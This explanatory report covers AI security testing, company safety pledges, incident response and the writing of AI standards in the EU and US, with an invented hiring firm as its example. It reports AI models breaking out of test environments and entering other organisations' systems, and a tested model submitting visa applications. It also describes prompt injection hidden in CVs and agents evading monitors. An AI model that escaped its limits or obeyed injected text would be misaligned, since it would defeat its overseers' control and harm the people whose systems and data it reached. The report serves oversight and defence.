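Generative models are also hard to test for security because, according to Vassilev and colleagues, they receive instructions and data through the same channel. A model given a CV as data, for example, may treat a sentence in it as an instruction. An attacker can write that instruction in plain English, so a test that looks only for strange or distorted inputs would miss it. European standards writers have begun to cover such attacks, but the draft of prEN 18282 has only about a page of measures specific to generative AI.

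Agents pose a further problem because they act in sequences of steps. If an agent chooses among ten possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences, far too many to test. Errors also accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, completes all 20 correctly only 82% of the time. The draft of part 3 notes that sampling can miss sequences that lead to a dangerous state, and that the likelihood of those sequences is difficult to estimate. It recommends statistical methods for such sequences only when the range of possible outputs is small enough.

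Testers can still learn from attacking the complete agent, with its tools and accounts, in a copy of its real setting. They may underestimate its weaknesses, because a real attacker may have more time, money or luck. Vassilev and colleagues therefore suggest designing some systems on the assumption that a model attackers can reach will produce malicious output. For Larkmoor, that would mean preventing a recruiting agent from sending CVs to any address that isn't the employer's, whatever the model outputs.

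### Should standards set fixed numbers?

As with limits on bias, companies that set their own robustness thresholds can choose thresholds their products already meet, provided they can justify the choice under part 3. A common threshold would let employers compare products and let a regulator identify a failure without first debating what counts as one. It would also help small companies, which may lack the expertise to justify their own.

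The main argument against fixed thresholds is that a score depends on the test used, as the altered CVs show. A company could meet an 80% mark by choosing easy alterations or by training on published test cases. Some measures do not support a pass mark. For two of the methods in part 3, which examine a model's mathematical structure, the draft advises comparing models with one another rather than judging one alone.

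Fixed numbers work even less well for security, because attackers invent new methods after a standard is published. A system that blocked 99% of known attacks in January might block a much smaller share of the attacks known by December, even if the system hasn't changed. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that supports continuous monitoring and updating of AI security.

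Numerical pass marks are most practical where a standard can fix the whole test, as car crash tests fix the speed, barrier and dummy. A standard for hiring software could specify the types of alteration, the share of each and the minimum number of CVs. It could also require the lower end of the interval to exceed the pass mark. Under that rule, Larkmoor's 81% would fail an 80% mark, because the interval starts at 78.6%. An independent body would have to keep the test CVs secret and replace them regularly, which would cost money.

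A security standard could specify how many days expert attackers get, how much they know about the system and which outcomes count as a failure, instead of setting a required score. A result such as "no applicant data leaked in ten days of attacks" would not prove that a system is safe, but an employer could compare it with another supplier's result from the same test.

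## Accountability: company commitments, outside assessment and incident reporting

Accountability means that an identifiable person or organisation answers for what an AI system does, corrects mistakes and faces consequences for serious ones. Without it, a company can fail a security test and leave the fault unfixed. Voluntary documents mostly help with naming responsible people and keeping records. In September 2026, six leading American companies also promised to bring in outside auditors, but the promise includes no compensation for people harmed and no penalty for companies that break it.

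### The parts of accountability

Suppose an update to the software of Larkmoor, the invented applicant-screening company, misreads a qualified applicant's CV and rejects her. Holding Larkmoor to account would take five things:

- a named manager who approved the update and has to explain it;
- records of what changed and when;
- an independent check, so that Larkmoor is not the only judge of its own work;
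- a remedy for the applicant, such as a new review or compensation;
- a consequence for Larkmoor, such as a fine or a lost contract.

| Document | Responsible person | Records | Independent check | Remedy | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles | Everyone, according to role | Enough to trace decisions | None | Information to challenge an output | None |
| NIST AI RMF | Senior executives | Yes | Outside assessors or uninvolved staff | A way to appeal | None |
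| ISO/IEC 42001 | Roles the company assigns | Yes | Auditors, if the company seeks a certificate | A way for outsiders to report harm | Loss of the certificate |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | The company describes its own arrangements | Public yearly report | None | None | Removal from the OECD's list |
| White House Accord (2026) | Internal team and board committee | Reports to the committee | Outside auditor or evaluator | The company fixes the fault | None |

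The remedies are the weakest part. Under the NIST framework, Larkmoor would set up a way for applicants to appeal (Measure 3.3), but the framework does not specify what a successful appeal should lead to. By the time an appeal succeeds, the employer may have filled the post. An applicant seeking compensation or a fine would have to rely on discrimination law, data protection law or the EU AI Act.

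### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. For example, they promised to have outside experts test their models before release, to protect unreleased model weights (the files that contain a trained model), and to report publicly on what their models could and could not do. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

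Jennifer Wang and three colleagues scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and gave points only for conduct that a company had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. The companies did worst on the security of model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 scored zero.

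A company that protected its models could still score zero, because companies have good reason to keep their security measures private. Outsiders then cannot tell whether the company kept its promise. An auditor could confirm that the protection exists without revealing how it works, but neither the 2023 pledge nor the study's method provided for such an audit.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy any AI model whose risks they could not keep below set limits. Each company agreed to set those limits in a safety framework and publish it by the next summit, in February 2025. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development*. Some of the original sixteen were from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, and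 four more companies joined later.

In the Seoul text, companies also promised to assign roles and responsibilities for safety, and to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risks. A company could keep the second promise by saying that no outsiders take part.

Twelve developers had published frameworks by March 2025, a month after the deadline, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), so at least eight of the 20 signatories had not. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, also found three policies that said only that the developer intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties.

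The frameworks have since become fuller but not much stricter. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated their frameworks, but that these had "weak teeth". They sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, so it is not a neutral judge, but readers can check for these gaps in the published frameworks. The index also notes that legal deadlines in the United States and the EU were approaching, so the new laws may have done more than the Seoul pledge to prompt the updates.

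All three assessments are based largely on what companies publish. Someone would need access to a company's internal decisions to find out whether it has ever held back a model because of its framework.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The newest pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, focuses on such access. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives of six companies: Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), Nvidia (Jensen Huang), OpenAI (Greg Brockman) and xAI (Elon Musk). Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined both earlier pledges, did not sign.

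The American Presidency Project, an archive at the University of California, Santa Barbara, hosts the text. The text is also titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", as Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Much of the wording is in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), and the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes most of the four "layers".

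| Layer | What the company promises | What the layer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats; keep them from hacking other systems | How well the controls must work |
| Internal team | Make sure that the controls work and that problems get fixed | Whether the team can stop a release |
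| Outside auditor or evaluator | Have an independent party assess whether the controls work | Who qualifies, what they may see and who reads the report |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors; make sure that problems get fixed | Who counts as independent, and what the committee can order |

Auditors under the Accord assess whether controls are "operating as intended", so their verdict depends on what the company intended. Suppose a developer designs a monitor to catch 60% of an agent's attempts to enter other people's systems, and it does. If the agent makes 1,000 attempts in a year, the monitor misses 400, but the auditor can truthfully report that the control works as intended. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 has the same weakness, because the company sets its own limits there too.

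The promise about hacking responds to earlier incidents. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed tests in which models went beyond their test environments.

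Companies can also ignore their own experts. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team alone would not prevent this, because executives could overrule it in the same way. The board committee is a better safeguard because it hears from executives and also receives reports from the internal team and the auditors.

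The committee's power to act on those reports depends on the company. In 2024, OpenAI gave a board safety committee the power to delay a model's release, but the Accord's four layers do not include this. Ownership can also limit a committee. Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta and could replace directors who blocked a launch, so a committee there might hesitate to oppose him even if it met every formal test of independence.

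The Accord names no enforcer and sets no penalty. According to Mascellino, Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The Accord does say that over time it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Some American states already require audits or incident reports from the largest developers.

A federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is following up on the pledge. Its leaders include the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The FTC can already act against companies that deceive consumers. If a signatory advertised an outside audit that never took place, the FTC might have a case. It would find an undemanding audit harder to challenge, because the Accord does not define an adequate audit.

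### The first deadlines

The Accord originally had no dates. On 3 December, the task force and the six companies agreed on some, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The December list names SpaceX, which now owns xAI.

| Date | What each company agreed to do by then |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team |
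| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Say publicly how and when it will introduce technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards that the controls must meet |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene its independent board committee to check that it is keeping to the Accord |

These dates are the main evidence of implementation so far, and most of them concern setting up the system, not results. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies have also made a weaker commitment to the board meeting than to the other steps. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, citing a Reuters report, quotes the White House as saying that they "will aim to" hold it.

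The order of the deadlines creates a problem. An auditor hired in December might have no minimum standards to audit against until the end of January, and the companies will write those standards themselves. The board committee could meet on or before the day the standards take effect, in which case its first compliance review would cover plans and appointments but no audit findings.

Under the Accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work, whereas the White House's December statement has companies hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", which could mean testing the models directly. Such testing could reveal a danger that the controls were never designed to catch, so a company that had its auditor assess only its controls would give its board less information.

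### Who counts as an independent assessor

Desai makes the most detailed criticism of the Accord. Her firm, Schellman, sells assessments of this kind and would probably gain business from stricter rules. She objects that the Accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality.

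Desai's commercial interest is a reason to look closely at her solution, but the gap she describes is plain from the text. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of business ties and an outside check on the quality of their work. Assessors would report what they examined, what they left out and what they found. She also warns against making assessments too expensive for small developers.

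Disclosure of business ties would matter in the largest arrangement announced so far, a partnership between Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic described it on 18 September, eleven days before the Accord, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Evaluators from Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will work inside Anthropic with roughly an employee's access. They can watch models during training, follow release decisions and talk to staff. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

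Embedded evaluators could discover things a visiting auditor would miss, such as a safety test that managers dropped to meet a launch date. But people who share an office with a developer's staff for years may start to see problems as the staff do. Accenture also has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, because the two companies have had a partnership since December 2025 to sell Claude to businesses. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether the approach will create meaningful oversight.

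Who pays the auditor can change what the auditor reports. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own environmental auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo and three colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely than those under the old system to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

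Repeat checks would settle fewer disputes in AI audits than in pollution audits. A second team can measure the smoke from a chimney again, but experts may disagree about whether a safety test on a language model was good enough. The other two changes could work for AI as they stand. Developers could pay into a shared fund, and an independent body could choose the auditor, whereas under the Accord each developer chooses its own.

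Other proposals focus on who should supervise the auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for many more auditors, credible oversight of them, clear liability rules and research into making AI systems easier to audit. It also calls for incentives that apply to every leading developer, including those outside the United States. Manheim, Martin and colleagues argue that fixed audit standards would multiply and soon fall behind the technology, so they propose a permanent board to keep audit methods up to date. Such a board could have decided before December what the six companies' auditors must examine, but without one, each company will settle this in a private contract.

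Liability rules would expose assessors to financial loss for careless work. If an auditor carelessly approved a developer's controls and a model then broke into a hospital's computers, the hospital might have trouble suing the auditor because there was no contract between them. Auditors who could be held liable would have a stronger reason to refuse an audit with a narrow scope. They would also charge more, and some firms might leave the market, which is already short of qualified people.

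### The supporters' case

Supporters see the Accord as proof that the industry can govern itself. Basu reports that Trump compared the Accord to a constitution and praised "tremendous self-policing", and that his adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Huang argued that trust and innovation are compatible, because "safety is how trust is earned". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Zuckerberg stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended.

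Speed is the best argument for this approach. The companies agreed to deadlines 65 days after signing. In Europe, the draft security standard for the AI Act was more than eight months late when its formal review began. A voluntary pledge is also easier to revise, and the signatories have agreed to meet regularly to update their standards as models improve. If Congress later wanted a law, it could learn from what the auditors had found useful.

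The argument about trust is weaker because customers and the public would have to trust an audit they had not read. Under the four layers, the auditors' findings go to a board committee, with no provision for publishing them. Even a short public summary of the audit's scope, its main findings and what the company had fixed would help, and it need not reveal how the company protects its models.

Amodei signed the Accord but called it only "a start", which seems fair. Neither earlier pledge committed companies to regular outside audits or an independent board committee, so the Accord adds two parts of accountability that were mostly missing. But it covers far fewer companies than the Seoul pledge and omits several subjects of the 2023 commitments, such as marking AI-generated content.

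### Ten practices for incidents

An incident report can make a company answer for a specific failure, while an audit mostly concerns its general arrangements. In October 2026, a State Department spokesman said that a model Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the incident prompted the Super Intelligence Force's first action. The task force adopted its charter within days, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It told AI developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

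NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), also from October, gives developers advice on handling such incidents. The NSA is the National Security Agency, and CISA is the agency that helps protect American infrastructure from cyberattacks. The ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but companies that use such agents can apply them too.

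| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls<br>2. Get the organisation and its staff ready to respond |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Check and secure the monitors themselves |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence<br>6. Limit and shut down unwanted activity |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before restarting the agent |
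| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties<br>9. Notify the government<br>10. Share information publicly |

Under the first practice, if Larkmoor tested a recruiting agent, it would give the agent access only to the data and tools it needed, tell it clearly what was off limits, and let it reach only approved websites. Larkmoor would also route all the agent's network traffic through a monitored gateway and give staff a quick way to stop the agent. It should assume that the agent will often find and exploit mistakes in its security settings. This is a stronger assumption than most companies make about ordinary software, which does not search for ways around restrictions.

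Under the second practice, Larkmoor would decide in advance how to score an incident's severity, rehearse its response and give outsiders a way to report problems. It would also work with independent auditors and evaluators, as the Accord's signatories have promised. The agencies list severity scores as a subject for future work, so for now developers may rate the same incident differently.

### What counts as an incident

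The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set or the operator's ability to oversee it. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have led to such an incident but did not.

The definition matters because it determines what companies would report. It could apply to Larkmoor's agent as follows:

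| Event | Control incident? |
|---|---|
| The agent finds a password in a shared file and uses it to enter an employer's personnel system | Yes |
| The agent tries the password, but the gateway blocks it | Probably a near-miss |
| Hidden text in a CV tells the agent to send out other applicants' details, and it does | No, because an attacker gave the instruction |
| The agent works within its limits but overlooks qualified people with career breaks | No, because it broke no limit |

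The third event could still be a cybersecurity incident, which companies handle under other rules. The fourth might harm far more people than the first, but neither set of rules would clearly cover it. Larkmoor would need a separate procedure for discriminatory results.

NIST's report on its May workshop, IR 8621, covers a wider range of incidents, including attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, according to NIST's summary. Participants discussed current practice, gaps in preparation and who should do what when something goes wrong. The report's suggestions for future work include updating NIST's general guide to cybersecurity incidents, SP 800-61, and helping model developers prepare for incidents. NIST also plans to look at how companies monitor systems, collect evidence and share information.

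Another task on the list is to clarify the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. Suppose Larkmoor's agent sends one applicant's salary history to another. The employer receives the complaint, Larkmoor has the record of what the agent did, and the language model's developer may be the only one who can explain why it happened. If each waits for the others to report the incident, it will go unreported. Larkmoor could prevent this by stating in its contracts who must report incidents and setting a deadline for passing on evidence.

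Incident totals, like scores for the Hiroshima reports, can make careful companies look worse. Suppose two developers each have 50 control incidents in a year. One detects 80% of them and reports 40, while the other detects 20% and reports 10. A reader comparing the totals would think the second developer safer, although it missed 40 incidents. The totals would be easier to interpret if companies also published how many hours their agents ran and how many planted incidents their monitors caught. Auditors under the Accord could check both numbers.

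## How voluntary standards are written and gain legal force

A voluntary standard gains legal force when a law, a public authority or a contract refers to it. The six companies in the White House Accord gave themselves about two months to adopt their own minimum standards. Formal standards take years because national bodies comment on drafts and then vote on them. In the EU, the Commission also decides whether authorities must presume that a company following a standard complies with part of the AI Act. By late October 2026, it had accepted one AI standard for this purpose, EN 18286 on quality management.

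### Who drafts, comments and votes

A new ISO/IEC standard on AI usually starts with a proposal from a national standards body, such as Britain's BSI or Germany's DIN. The members of SC 42, the AI subcommittee, vote on the proposal, and several of them must also offer experts to do the work. The experts write a draft, and the national bodies comment on it until no serious objection remains. They then have 12 weeks to vote on the full text. The draft passes if two-thirds of the subcommittee's voting members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes, excluding abstentions, are against.

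Companies have no vote of their own. Larkmoor, the invented applicant-screening company, could join the AI committee of NSAI, the Irish standards body, help write Ireland's comments and ask NSAI to nominate one of its engineers as an expert. Larkmoor would pay for the engineer's time and travel. Losing an engineer for one day a week would affect a company of 300 people far more than it would affect Microsoft, so large companies find it easier to take part.

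CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies, work in a similar way through their joint committee, JTC 21:

| Step | ISO/IEC (SC 42) | CEN-CENELEC (JTC 21) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Proposal that the members approve | Proposal, often after a request from the Commission |
| Drafting | Experts from national bodies | Experts from national bodies; Commission officials observe |
| Comments | National bodies and partner organisations | Public enquiry through national bodies; partner organisations |
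| Final vote | One vote per country | Votes also weighted by population |
| After publication | Each country decides whether to adopt the standard | Every member must adopt it unchanged |

The rule in the last row makes European standards more powerful even without a law behind them. CEN's members are the standards bodies of 34 countries, including non-EU countries such as Türkiye and the United Kingdom. Once they adopt a European standard, they must also withdraw any conflicting national standard.

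### The October 2025 shortcut

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI, with a deadline of April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. In October, their technical boards responded with measures to speed up the work. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* calls these measures exceptional and temporary.

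A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The wider working groups would then give final comments on the drafts before the public enquiry. If the national bodies approved a draft at the enquiry stage, CEN and CENELEC would publish it without a final vote.

Committees could already skip the final vote when an approved draft needed no technical changes. The October decision was exceptional because JTC 21 would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard, after the first had come out.

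Suppose a disability organisation noticed during the enquiry that a draft bias test ignored small groups of applicants. If enough national bodies still approved the draft, the flaw would stay in the first version, and companies could base their tests on it. The Commission could still refuse to give that version legal effect, but this would cause the delay the shortcut was meant to avoid.

EN 18286 still went to a final vote, although it reached the enquiry stage two weeks after the decision. The enquiry closed on 22 January 2026, and the standard's CEN-CENELEC catalogue entry records that the formal vote closed on 11 June, so skipping the vote could have saved about 20 weeks.

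### From request to presumption of conformity

A European standard for the AI Act passes through five steps:

1. **Request.** The Commission tells CEN and CENELEC which legal requirements the standards should cover. Its request for the AI Act lists ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.
2. **Drafting.** JTC 21 writes the standards. Seven Commission officials attend as observers, explain the law and point out problems, but they do not draft or vote.
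3. **Assessment.** The Commission checks the finished text against the act and the request.
4. **Citation.** If satisfied, it publishes the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal.
5. **Objection.** The European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference.

According to a European Commission Q&A page, citation creates the presumption of conformity, which shifts the burden of proof to an authority that doubts a company's compliance. But a cited standard on record-keeping would not help the company in a dispute about accuracy.

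In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, the European Commission said its officials assess standards using a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard should be consistent with EU law and avoid interpreting it. Its wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and other people should be able to repeat its tests and get an objective result.

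In February 2025, about a dozen officials tested this checklist on all the drafts. They found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The original deadline was only two months away, so the Commission must have known by then that it was unrealistic.

The ban on arbitrary choices could correct the main weakness of the voluntary frameworks, which is that they let a company set its own limit for bias or errors. But the ban will be hard to apply. For example, the draft cybersecurity standard has less than a page on what counts as passing a test. If the Commission enforces its checklist strictly, it may have to reject drafts that are already late.

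If the standards are missing or inadequate, the act allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself, with the same legal effect. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so at that stage, but would reconsider if CEN and CENELEC delivered standards that did not satisfy the act.

### EN 18286, the first cited standard

JTC 21 approved work on EN 18286 in October 2024. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication at the end of that month.

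The Commission has since cited EN 18286. Digital Policy Alert identifies the legal act as Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which made the standard applicable on 14 October 2026. The European Parliament research service's *AI Act* (2025), updated a week later, confirms that one harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October and that the rest were still in development. Some commercial catalogues still list EN 18286 as "not harmonized", so buyers should check the Official Journal.

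EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. "Quality" here means compliance with all the act's duties for providers, rather than a good product. EN 18286 therefore differs from ISO/IEC 42001, the certifiable international standard on AI management, although the two cover many of the same processes.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
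|---|---|---|
| Aim | Help an organisation manage AI responsibly | Help a provider comply with the AI Act |
| Risks | Those that matter under the organisation's own criteria | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Controls | The organisation selects them and gives reasons | No selection from a list |
| After sale | Monitoring according to the chosen controls | Separate clauses on monitoring and on reporting serious incidents |
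| Presumption of conformity | No | Yes, for the requirements it covers |

The Commission considered using ISO/IEC 42001 but ruled it out because the standard's idea of risk and overall objective differed from the act's. Another problem was that ISO/IEC 42001 lets providers choose controls from a list. Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on the draft, explains that a harmonised standard may not allow this.

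Larkmoor left its hiring software out of its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, although that software is the only system the company cannot exclude under the AI Act.

Larkmoor can still reuse much of its existing work. An annex to the October 2025 draft matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, and the draft lets a company add the new requirements to a management system it already runs. Larkmoor would have to add a strategy for complying with the act, a procedure for reporting serious incidents to authorities, and checks on whether a change to the software requires a new assessment. It would not need an outside certificate, because the act lets providers of most high-risk systems, including hiring software, assess their own compliance.

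EN 18286 is also a poor fit for one item on the Commission's checklist. Requirements are supposed to concern a product's design and properties, not the competence or resources of the company behind it, but the draft covers these too. The act requires a management system, so the Commission had little choice but to be flexible on this point. The standard can require a provider to check its error rates and act on them, but other standards will have to cover accuracy itself.

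It is also legally uncertain whether the presumption covers the duty to have a quality management system. That duty is in Article 17 of the act, but in its 2025 request the European Commission describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15. Before the citation, Smith wrote only that the standard would "hopefully" create a presumption for Article 17. The citation shows that the Commission is willing to treat the standard as evidence of compliance, but a court would ultimately decide how far the presumption reaches.

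### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation of 8 July 2026, changed when parts of the AI Act apply. Its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gives the delay in standards as one reason.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on general-purpose AI models; most provisions on penalties |
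| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, with enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | Prohibitions that the Omnibus added; marking of AI-generated content by certain systems already on sale before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring (Annex III) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products that already have EU safety rules (Annex I) |

Larkmoor therefore has until 2 December 2027 to comply, 16 months longer than under the original act. It can already use EN 18286, which has been cited, but it may have to wait for the standards on risk management, data and accuracy.

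The Commission had originally proposed that the duties for high-risk systems start only once standards and other support were in place, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Companies would not have had to comply without a standard, but those that wanted a later start would have had a reason to slow the drafting, since their own employees sit on the committee. Fixed dates remove that incentive, but if JTC 21 is late again, the duties will apply without the standards.

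### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

The EU has no harmonised standards for general-purpose AI models, such as the language model inside Larkmoor's software, and by October 2026 the Commission had not asked for any. The EU relies instead on a code of practice that independent experts wrote and published in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to the most capable models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

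The act lets developers use the code to show compliance until a harmonised standard exists. According to the Parliament's research service, however, the code cannot create a presumption of conformity. A signatory can point to the code when the Commission asks how it meets its duties, but the Commission does not have to presume that it meets them. Meta has the same duties as the signatories but has to demonstrate compliance in some other way.

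Under Commitment 8 of the code, developers must assign four responsibilities for a model's risks: overseeing them, owning them, supporting and monitoring the people who manage them, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. They must also give the people responsible enough money, staff, information and computing power. A developer that made an engineer the owner of cyberattack risk but provided no computing budget for tests would not meet the commitment.

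DG CNECT, the Commission's digital department, published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* in October 2026. The study analyses how to interpret these duties. It examines the code's wording, its purpose and related law, much as a lawyer would when interpreting legislation, although the code is voluntary. It also compares the code with practice in other safety-critical industries and offers a checklist.

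### US state laws

Some American states have tried to reward companies for following a standard. Colorado's AI act of 2024 went furthest. It would have given a defence to a company that found and corrected a violation and also followed the NIST AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent framework. Colorado postponed the act and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower law on automated decisions that applies from January 2027. The new law omits the framework defence, so a company that adopted the NIST framework mainly for protection in Colorado has lost that benefit.

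Texas has kept a similar defence. Its Responsible AI Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, bans a short list of practices, such as developing AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A company can defend itself if it discovered the violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. If NIST revises the profile, the defence changes with it, without a vote in the Texas legislature.

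Larkmoor would rarely need the defence. The three-percentage-point gap between groups in its first test was unintended, and under the Texas act unequal results alone do not prove intent. A rejected applicant would have to rely on other discrimination law. Following the NIST framework might help Larkmoor show that it took care, but it would not be a complete defence under that law.

Three states regulate developers of the most advanced models:

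| State | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 | Start of 2027 |

California's law requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices into their safety frameworks. The law names no particular standard, so each developer decides which ones are relevant. This keeps the law up to date without new legislation, but two developers could rely on very different documents and both comply.

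New York's deadline for reporting incidents is the strictest of these, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the Illinois audits are the first that any state has required of frontier developers. The auditors will need criteria, but no accredited standard yet exists for auditing a frontier developer's safety work. A standards committee that started now would have to work unusually fast to finish one by 2028.

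### Public procurement and private contracts

A public buyer can make a standard compulsory for its suppliers without a new law. Under EU procurement rules, a city that buys hiring software may ask for ISO/IEC 42001 certification but must add "or equivalent". Larkmoor could win the contract without a certificate if it proved that its arrangements were as good. The rule protects companies that cannot afford an audit in time, though a busy official may find it easier to accept a certificate than to study the alternative.

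The EU also offers public buyers model contract clauses on AI, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The clauses cover topics such as risk management, data and human oversight. A city can use them before the AI Act's duties apply. In the United States, the White House budget office instructed federal agencies in April 2025 to put conditions in AI contracts. One condition bars suppliers from using an agency's non-public data to train publicly available models without the agency's explicit consent.

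The wording of a private contract determines whether its reference to a standard has any effect. Suppose an employer's contract requires Larkmoor to "follow the NIST AI RMF". The framework lets users choose among its 72 outcomes, so Larkmoor could claim to follow it after skipping the bias tests. The employer would leave much less room for dispute if it used NIST's list to write its own standard. For example, the contract could require Larkmoor to test at least 5,000 qualified applicants every six months, report the error rate for each group, and correct any gap above two percentage points.

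Standards can also affect a company that never agreed to them. In a negligence case, a judge may use a widely accepted standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done. If most makers of hiring software tested for bias under ISO/IEC guidance and Larkmoor did not, it would have to explain why.

### Who has influence in JTC 21

Who writes a standard matters more as the standard gains legal force. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated European work on AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations and meeting minutes, make consultants disclose their clients, and improve the balance between interests.

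The Commission answered that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of JTC 21. The figure comes from a questionnaire that the committee's own inclusiveness group launched in March 2025. It is weak evidence because it depends on who replied. Suppose a committee has 150 experts, 90 of them from industry. If 30% of the industry experts and 60% of the others reply, there will be 27 respondents from industry and 36 from elsewhere. Experts from outside industry would then make up 57% of respondents but only 40% of the committee.

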